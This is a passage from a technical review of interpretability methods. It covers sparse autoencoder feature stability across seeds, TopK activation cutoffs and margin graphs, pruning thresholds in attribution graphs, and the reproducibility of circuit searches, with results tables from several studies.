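The subspace is also far larger in GPT-2. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. Finding such a large subspace again is weaker evidence of shared structure than finding a plane again would be. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

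### SAE type, training length and pooled dictionaries

The type of SAE affects stability even when the model and dictionary size stay the same. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
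| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct activations less accurately. However, greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and has about a third as many unstable features as TopK. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, gains stability while losing less reconstruction accuracy than ReLU.

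Allowing more active features per token makes TopK SAEs less stable, sometimes sharply. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia 70M, 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. With 256, most features never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. These figures may overstate how well independently trained dictionaries agree, because all the SAEs saw the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. They also used one in their own study, as did Paulo and Belrose.

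Another way to get a stable dictionary is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its average interpretability score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary SAE, but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted feature removal. A dictionary built from the least common features still performed much worse.

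During the further training, some of the recurring features drifted towards directions that recur less often. The researchers take this as a sign that less stable directions still help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs to produce a single final one.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) trains dictionaries by solving for the best sparse combination of features separately for each activation, instead of using an encoder to estimate it in one step. The resulting dictionaries were more consistent across seeds in both language and vision models, which suggests that some seed dependence comes from the encoder's poor estimates.

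### Whether matched features have matching effects

A circuit assigns a causal role to each node, so researchers also need to know whether removing a feature and removing its match have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its one-to-one match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

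$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

Li scored 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. In the table, a close match has encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
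| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Pairs that were close matches | 20% | 52% | 79% |
| Pairs that passed | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Close matches that passed | 59% | 79% | 89% |

Every pair that passed was a close match. No pair passed when the second SAE's decoder directions were random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. High similarity is therefore informative, but the usual cutoff of 0.7 is too lenient for claims about causal effect, since 11% to 41% of close matches failed. The best cutoffs on a separate set of SAEs were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Using them to predict which pairs would pass in the three settings gave the wrong result for at most 3.4% of pairs.

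Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, and decoder similarity cannot detect this difference. Comparing what the two features added to the layer on the same images gave a better prediction. It was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs and did not require running the rest of the model. Circuit researchers could use the same check before treating two nodes as equivalent.

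The test also bears on whether unstable features are different descriptions of the same content. If they are, some combination of features in the second SAE might reproduce the effect of a feature that has no close match. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature's contribution. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs that were not close matches passed the test.

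This counts against the simplest form of the idea, in which a fixed mixture of features can replace the missing one. A mixture that changes from input to input might still replace it. The results come from vision models and small dictionaries trained on 4,000 images, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

### Readable features in random models and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature with a clear description is something the model has learned, as researchers often assume. They trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters,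 the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

A transformer with random weights still gives each token a consistent starting vector, and its layers preserve much of the difference between tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a particular word, and a description such as "the word 'lemon'" is accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

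In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that average interpretability scores can fail to reflect what SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

Recurrence across seeds distinguishes trained models from untrained ones much better than the accuracy of feature descriptions does. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2, few features recurred across seeds, although many still had accurate descriptions.

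Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the dictionary random. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting directions. In another, training could move them, but only while their cosine similarity with those directions stayed at least 0.8. A third version froze the encoder instead. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts, and editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

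| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary whose decoder was kept near its random initial values also scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

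The comparison is weaker evidence against fully trained SAEs than it first appears. An interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls, and both versions with a restricted decoder still trained the encoder normally. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A decoder vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so it is far from purely random. Across all the models and SAE types tested, full training gave significantly better results in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

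But the restricted decoder shows that good scores don't require reproducible features. If decoder vectors from two seeds start out perpendicular and both move as far as allowed towards the same concept, their similarity would be only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, well below the cutoff for a match. Ordinary training may sometimes produce a milder version of this. After a twentieth of its training, one unrestricted SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starts.

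An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. This advantage did not carry over to real language models, where TopK SAEs with random parts again came close to fully trained ones.

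A readable description is good evidence of which texts activate a feature. A comparison with a random model can test whether the model learned that feature, and an ablation can test whether the model uses it for the behaviour under study. Recurrence across seeds adds some support, but dictionaries from every seed can contain the same error. For example, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the starting weights, so a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short" could recur in every dictionary.

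## Cutoffs for active features and pruning thresholds

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features per layer, while a readable circuit has perhaps a few dozen nodes. Two cutoffs account for most of this reduction. The activation cutoff decides which features count as active on a token, and researchers choose its form before they train the dictionary. The pruning threshold removes weak nodes and edges from the graph of active features, and researchers can change it for each prompt.

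### Which features count as active

An SAE's encoder scores every feature on every token. TopK keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as activations, ReLU keeps every positive score, and JumpReLU keeps each score above the feature's own threshold.

Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features, and the scores are 5.0 for A, 3.0 for B and 2.9 for C. Ablating a feature in an earlier layer then lowers B's score by 0.2. B now ranks below C, so B's activation falls from 3.0 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 2.9. In a ReLU dictionary, all three features would be active before and after the ablation, and B's activation would fall only to 2.8. A ReLU feature can also switch off, but its activation shrinks gradually to zero. A JumpReLU feature can drop suddenly to zero, as B did, but no other feature has to switch on as a result.

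An attribution graph cannot predict such a swap, because it contains only the features that were active before the ablation. In the TopK example, it would put B at 2.8 and leave C out. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often such swaps happen, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, with each pair covering the residual stream at two neighbouring layers. On 512 tokens, Li zeroed the active features in the earlier layer one at a time and recomputed the later layer exactly.

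Removing a feature switched at least one feature in the later layer on or off in 74% to 89% of cases. Weakening a feature by 10% did so in only 19% to 25%. When a removal switched features, the switched features accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the total change in the later layer's activations, measured by squared size.

With a pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a feature switched others on or off in 69% of cases, but these accounted for only 5% of the change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs came from different software libraries and were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation cutoff. Even so, the two definitions imply a large gap.

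### Predicting which features switch

Li proposes a correction called the margin graph. A feature's margin is the distance its score must move, with the other scores fixed, before the feature switches on or off. In the example, B and C both have a margin of 0.1. Let $s$ be the scores in the later layer, $a$ the activations, and $d$ the change in scores that the edges predict. The two predictions for the new activations are

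$$a_{\text{usual}} = a + R\,d, \qquad a_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}(s + d)$$

where $R$ discards the predicted change for every feature that was inactive beforehand. The margin graph keeps those changes and picks the top $k$ features again. The table gives the median error relative to the size of the true change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change at all has an error of 1.

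| SAEs | Feature removed: usual graph | Feature removed: margin graph | Feature weakened by 10%: usual graph | Feature weakened by 10%: margin graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

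For TopK SAEs, the usual graph predicts the effect of removing a whole feature only slightly better than a baseline that assumes no change. It predicts the effects of small changes well, because few features then cross the cutoff.

Most of the improvement comes from ranking the features again. When Li used the predicted scores of all features but kept the old cutoff, the error on the first pair was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph, with both figures pooled over three strengths of intervention. On the same pair, the margin graph lost its advantage over the usual graph when Li ablated all 16 active features at once, with errors of 0.670 and 0.631 respectively. Rerunning the layer was also faster than building the margin graph, taking 2.9 instead of 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, so a researcher who needs only the new activations can recompute them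 directly.

The margin graph could be more useful for finding inactive features that matter. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher needs to know why these features are off, but an attribution graph omits them because they are inactive. *Circuit Tracing* found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and also suggests searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. On the public TopK pairs, the margin graph predicted 82% to 92% of the features that switched on, and 80% to 90% of the features it predicted did switch on.

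The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* use JumpReLU, so their features can also switch abruptly. Li defines the margin for JumpReLU but tests only TopK and ReLU, so how often features switch abruptly in the *Circuit Tracing* graphs is unknown.

### Accurate features and inaccurate outputs

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement with the first pair of SAEs, writing the predicted layer-4 features back into the model and running the remaining layers. Li then compared the predicted change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the change the ablation actually caused. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

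This happens because a swap of features can be much larger than the change in the activation they describe. When B drops from 3.0 to 0 and C rises from 0 to 2.9, the SAE's reconstruction loses 3.0 units in one direction and gains 2.9 in another. If the directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 4.2 units, even though the scores barely changed. Across the public TopK pairs, the median contribution of the switching features was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change in activation. Normally, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that part fixed, so the excess reached the output.

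Many of the swaps therefore change the dictionary's description much more than they change the model. This matters for error nodes, which researchers often hold constant when they intervene on a graph. The problem is worse over two layers. Li predicted the features in layer 5 by passing the change in layer 4 through the SAE's features alone, and the prediction error was 0.996 even when the layer-4 features were exactly right. When Li instead passed the predicted change in the full activation, the error was 0.053. A calculation along a path through residual-stream SAEs can therefore miss almost all of an effect if it ignores changes in reconstruction error.

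The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs in a very small model. It does not show whether the margin graph would select better or worse circuits.

### Activation cutoffs and differences between seeds

The activation cutoff also accounts for some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs from six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active per token. Li then tried to reproduce the edges of one seed's graph from those of another, and scored each reproduction by the share of the original graph's squared edge weights it recovered, so a perfect score is 1.

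The graph of all features, active or not, scored 0.22 when features were matched one to one. The score rose to 0.57 when Li wrote each feature's direction as a weighted sum of up to 32 directions from the other dictionary. Random sums of the same length scored lower for every pair of seeds. One counterpart was enough for only 20% of the decoder directions, so most features had been recombined rather than copied.

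A circuit normally includes only active features. For the edges between the first seed's active features, the weighted sums scored 0.85 when every feature in the second dictionary was available, but 0.47 when only its active features were.

Most of the missing weight was on features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss between seeds, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two seeds can therefore contain similar information about the edges and still give different graphs, because some of that information is above the cutoff in one seed and below it in the other. The same happened when Li kept the starting weights fixed and changed only the order of the training data, with a fall from 0.85 to 0.51.

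This is evidence that comparing only active features overstates the disagreement between seeds. But including the features just below the cutoff would make the graphs much larger, and a sum of up to 32 directions is hard to treat as one node.

### Pruning by cumulative influence

A graph of active features is usually still too large to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, about a hundred features are active at each token position, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The paper therefore keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output, counting both direct and indirect paths.

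They begin with the same rescaled edges as the replacement score, so the edges into each node sum to 1. Suppose the output receives 0.6 of its input from node X and 0.4 from node Y, and X receives half of its own input from Y. The influence of X is 0.6. The influence of Y is 0.4 directly plus 0.6 × 0.5 through X, or 0.7 in total. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

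$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

When the graph has several possible output tokens, the researchers weight each by its probability. They then sort the nodes by influence, calculate each node's share of the total, and add up the shares, starting with the largest. They keep nodes as long as the running total is at most a threshold, 80% by default.

The researchers then prune the edges of the smaller graph. They score each edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by the influence of the node it points to, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, although the reduction depends on prompt length. The pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

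The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable. A graph that keeps 80% of the summed influence does not necessarily account for 80% of the output, because a path through three nodes adds to the influence of all three.

The same threshold can remove much more from one graph than from another. For the image model FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues also keep 98% of the edge score, but they apply the threshold separately to edges from image nodes and edges from text nodes. Pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, far smaller reductions than in *Circuit Tracing*.

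*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a method that prunes edges using either one fixed cutoff for every edge or a separate cumulative cutoff for each pair of layers. The cumulative cutoff prevents layers with large scores from determining which edges survive elsewhere. The method then discards everything that no longer has a path to the output, so removing one weak edge can delete a whole branch, including strong edges further back.

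### What happens when a node splits

Suppose four nodes have influence shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. With a threshold of 0.80, the first two stay, because their shares add up to 0.80. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits the 0.30 node into six features with shares of 0.05 each. Adding the shares from largest to smallest gives running totals of 0.50, 0.62, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The graph now keeps the nodes with shares of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.08, but only two of the six new features.

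The graph now has five nodes instead of two, although the model has not changed. It now includes the 0.12 and 0.08 nodes, and the concept that had 0.30 of the influence now appears to have 0.10. If the other three features are the same in both dictionaries, the two graphs share one of six distinct nodes, giving a Jaccard index of 0.17.

Other pruning rules behave differently. One rule sets a minimum strength for each node or edge. ACDC, the patching-based search of Conmy and colleagues, applies such a rule to edges. It works backwards from the output, ablates one edge at a time, and drops the edge if the metric changes by less than a threshold. Another rule keeps a fixed number of nodes. The table applies each rule to the example.

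| Rule | Before the split | After the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative influence up to 0.80 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.08, two fragments |
| At least 0.10 for each node | 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 | 0.50, 0.12 |
| Top two nodes | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.12 |

A cutoff that sets a minimum strength or keeps a fixed number of features removes the split concept completely. Testing edges one at a time, as ACDC does, doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each of the six fragments has a single edge, and removing that edge changes the metric by 0.05, all six edges can fall below a threshold of 0.10, even though removing them together changes the metric by 0.30.

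The numbers are invented, but similar splits occur in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. The researchers often group features with related meanings into one "supernode" by hand. If they grouped the six fragments before pruning, the combined node would have the original share of 0.30. If they grouped them after pruning, it would include only the two that survived.

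A score cutoff can also remove nodes that have their effect mainly in combination with other nodes. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) gives the example of the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit that steer later heads away from the repeated name, which may have low scores although the circuit needs them. The paper's method uses a cutoff only to narrow the candidates, then applies a technique from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues. This technique uses optimisation to choose a set of edges together, so that the circuit's output stays close to the model's. The researcher still has to set the share of edges to remove.

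### Keeping a fixed number of features

Chen and colleagues tested how much the ranking method matters when the number of nodes is fixed. For each prompt, they kept the $K$ highest-ranked features of a cross-layer transcoder. The table shows the KL divergence between the pruned replacement model's predictions and those of Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task. Lower values are better.

| Ranking method | $K = 50$ | $K = 100$ | $K = 200$ | $K = 400$ | $K = 800$ |
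| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Ablating one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

The gradient and RelP rankings are close on this measure throughout, but they differ in faithfulness when $K$ is small. At 50 features, faithfulness was 0.27 for the gradient ranking and 0.15 for RelP. At 400, it was 0.58 and 0.57. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between these methods matters little from about 400 features onwards, because both sets then include most of the important ones. But they did not check how much the sets overlap, so the two could still contain many different features.

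Ranking features by their individual ablation effects worked best at 50 features but hardly improved as more were added. Of the roughly 4,200 features active on an average Llama prompt, only about 255 had any effect when ablated alone. In Gemma 2 2B, about 185 of 5,200 did. Once those features run out, the ranking is essentially random. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to redundancy, since other features can compensate for the missing one.

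Many features that have no effect when ablated individually must still matter in combination. The top 400 features in the ablation ranking normally include every feature with an individual effect, yet the KL divergence is still 1.19, compared with 0.53 for the top 400 in the gradient ranking.

To find such combinations near the cutoff, Chen and colleagues measured what they call synergy. If $M$ is the amount of behaviour that a set of features recovers, the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ is

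$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

If each feature alone recovers 0.1 and both together recover 0.35, the synergy is 0.15. The researchers moved features up the ranking if they had positive synergy with features already in the circuit. At $K = 50$, this lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22, about the level that the plain gradient ranking reached with 75 features. At $K = 200$ and above, the reranking made no difference.

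One feature that this method recovered responds to tokens starting with "J". It had positive synergy with a later feature for given names, but strongly negative synergy with another, for "Jacob". Chen and colleagues interpret the negative value as redundancy. The "J" and "Jacob" features resemble the general and specific features that appear in splitting and absorption, so overlap between a dictionary's features can affect which ones pass the cutoff.

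A strict limit can also remove part of the explanation. In one prompt, Arthur and Ruby argue, and then Ruby speaks to Arthur. One feature is active on the "and" between the two names, and the circuit includes it at $K = 100$ but not at $K = 50$. A researcher who saw only the smaller circuit would have no evidence that the model represents the two names as a pair.

### Comparing pruning settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much the pruning thresholds alone can change a graph. The study used public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, Parekh built one attribution graph and pruned it with several combinations of node and edge thresholds. The stability of an edge $e$ is the share of settings that keep it:

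$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{\text{number of settings}}$$

Across nine threshold settings, the average Jaccard index between two pruned graphs of the same prompt was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Each pair of graphs came from the same model, dictionary and prompt, so the thresholds caused the whole difference.

Differences in graph size alone lower the index, so it does not show that two-thirds of each graph was wrong, or even that the graphs gave conflicting explanations. Parekh also chose settings that would produce different graphs, and a narrower range would have given more overlap.

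The consensus circuit contains only the edges that appear at every setting. If the settings are nested, so that each graph lies inside the next larger one, the consensus is just the tightest graph and adds nothing. Parekh's nested settings ranged from 60% of node influence and 95% of edge influence to 90% and 99%, with the *Circuit Tracing* defaults in between. In a test on 20 prompts with three nested settings, only 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any graph were in the tightest one.

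Parekh therefore paired loose node thresholds with tight edge thresholds, and the reverse. One setting kept nodes up to 60% of cumulative influence and edges up to 99%, which left few nodes but most of their edges. Another used 90% for nodes and 95% for edges. The consensus across nine such settings differed from all nine individual graphs on 42 of 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts.

The consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the graphs, but its edges had 81% of the full graph's total edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. However, an equal number of random edges from the union did at least as well on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts. The best single setting for each prompt, chosen afterwards, would have beaten the consensus on 44 of those 50 prompts.

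#### The patching test

Patching gives better evidence that the consensus is important to the model. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Average shift |
| --- | --- |
| All nodes from any setting | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
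| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 |
| Nodes matched for influence, same number | 1.6 |

The consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift that all the nodes produced together, far more than either control. The test did not include an ordinary pruned graph of the same size, so it does not show that a consensus works better than one strict threshold. It also tested nodes, while the stability scores are for edges. In a separate test, edge stability correlated only weakly with ablation effects (0.29).

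The prompts were short factual completions such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia, and the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Parekh stresses that stability is relative to the chosen settings. Adding one very strict setting could remove many edges from the consensus. Since every setting uses the same attribution graph, the method cannot be used to check whether an edge depends on the dictionary or its activation cutoff. A concept split into several weak features could fail to reach the consensus even if its combined influence were large.

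### Influence as a ranking

A threshold can only work well if the features are ranked well. *Circuit Tracing* tested ranking by influence by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the resulting change in the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. This supports using influence to find features that affect the output, but those features may not be the ones that determine a particular answer.

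In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". At their influence threshold, the graph for this prompt had 1,182 features. Their method used related prompts to test what each feature responded to, and sorted 458 of the features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

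To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, city or capital and amplified those for another. If the features represent the right concepts, the model should name the second state's capital. For each pair of states, they tried several combinations of groups and several strengths and kept the best. The best intervention succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs. Changing the most influential features instead, with the same total influence, succeeded for 4.2%, and changing random features succeeded for 0.7%.

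The influential features probably did badly because many of them are involved in both prompts, such as those that detect a request for a capital. Changing those features can affect the output without replacing Texas with another state. The number of features does not explain the failure, since about 100 influential features redirected the answer to Austin from only 6 of the 49 other states, while the grouped features did so from 40.

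Birardi and Paulo also had a graph for the Dallas prompt that a person had reduced to 21 features in five groups. Amplifying those features changed the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 states, almost as many as with their own much larger groups. But only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through the 21 features, compared with 53% for the 458 features. A circuit small enough to read can control an answer well while leaving most of the traced influence unexplained.

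## Repeating a circuit search on new data and with new settings

Different pruning thresholds can produce different circuits from the same edge scores. The scores also change when a researcher repeats the search with other prompts, another kind of ablation or another way of averaging, even when the nodes are the same attention heads and MLP blocks.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit search as a statistical estimate. Patching an edge $e$ on prompt $i$ gives a score $S_i(e)$. The researcher wants the edge's average score over all prompts of that kind, but has only a sample of $n$ prompts:

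$$\hat{\mu}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(e)$$

The search then keeps the edges with the strongest averages. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.50 and 0.48, the cutoff falls between them, and sampling error moves each estimate by about 0.05. Either edge could end up in the circuit, so a small error in the scores can change the graph.

To measure the variation between prompts, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately, on the Mary-and-John sentences and on the task of completing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the scores with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The patching scores contain no approximation error, so their variation shows that edges matter more on some prompts than on others. With a standard deviation of half the mean, an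 average over 100 prompts is typically off by about 5%, but an edge whose average is precisely estimated can still be unimportant on many individual prompts.

### New prompts

To see how this variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. It builds a new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original one and allowing repeats, so some prompts appear twice and about a third are left out. They ran EAP-IG on 100 such datasets for each model and task. They also ran it on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts, except for the agreement prompts, which were too simple to paraphrase. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the edges of two circuits.

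| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year range, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year range, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
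| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Overall average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The bootstrap changed the circuits most, which is odd because it reuses the original prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges are sensitive to sampling, while the general mechanism is robust to changes in wording. But for Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John sentences, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the conditions may also have differed in other ways.

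Many of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. On the Mary-and-John and agreement tasks, the Llama models' bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be. GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuits disagreed with the full model on only 11% of prompts, and their overlap was higher, at 0.67.

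### New settings

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and changed the settings. They varied the scoring formula, whether scores were summed across prompts or their median was taken, and the values that replace ablated activations. They used seven combinations of settings to find circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on the year-range task and 0.071 on the Mary-and-John sentences.

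This model's circuits had between 3 and 33 edges across the three tasks, so a few edges could change the overlap index a lot. The overlap of 0.086 came from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three, and the overlap of 0.071 came from circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared one. One more shared edge would have raised the second pair's index to 0.15.

Differences in circuit size also lowered some overlap values. For Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced a Mary-and-John circuit of 448 edges. This circuit contained all seven edges of the median circuit, but its overlap with the median circuit was only 0.016.

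When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the year-range task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the Jaccard index weights every edge equally, so it might not reveal a stable core surrounded by edges that vary from circuit to circuit.

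They propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They describe this minimum as tentative and want the field to discuss it. In their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small's agreement circuits met it, and for that task the standard settings returned a circuit with a single edge. A minimum for overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the circuit's size and faithfulness.

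### Ablation and the faithfulness score

A circuit's score can change even when its edges do not. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the Mary-and-John sentences, two of the seven settings returned the same six edges. The circuit's output differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts under one setting and 82% under the other, presumably because the two settings used different values for the parts of the model outside the circuit.

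Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found this with the circuit that Wang and colleagues drew by hand. The original score of 87% came from replacing heads with averages at the token positions where the circuit did not use them. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

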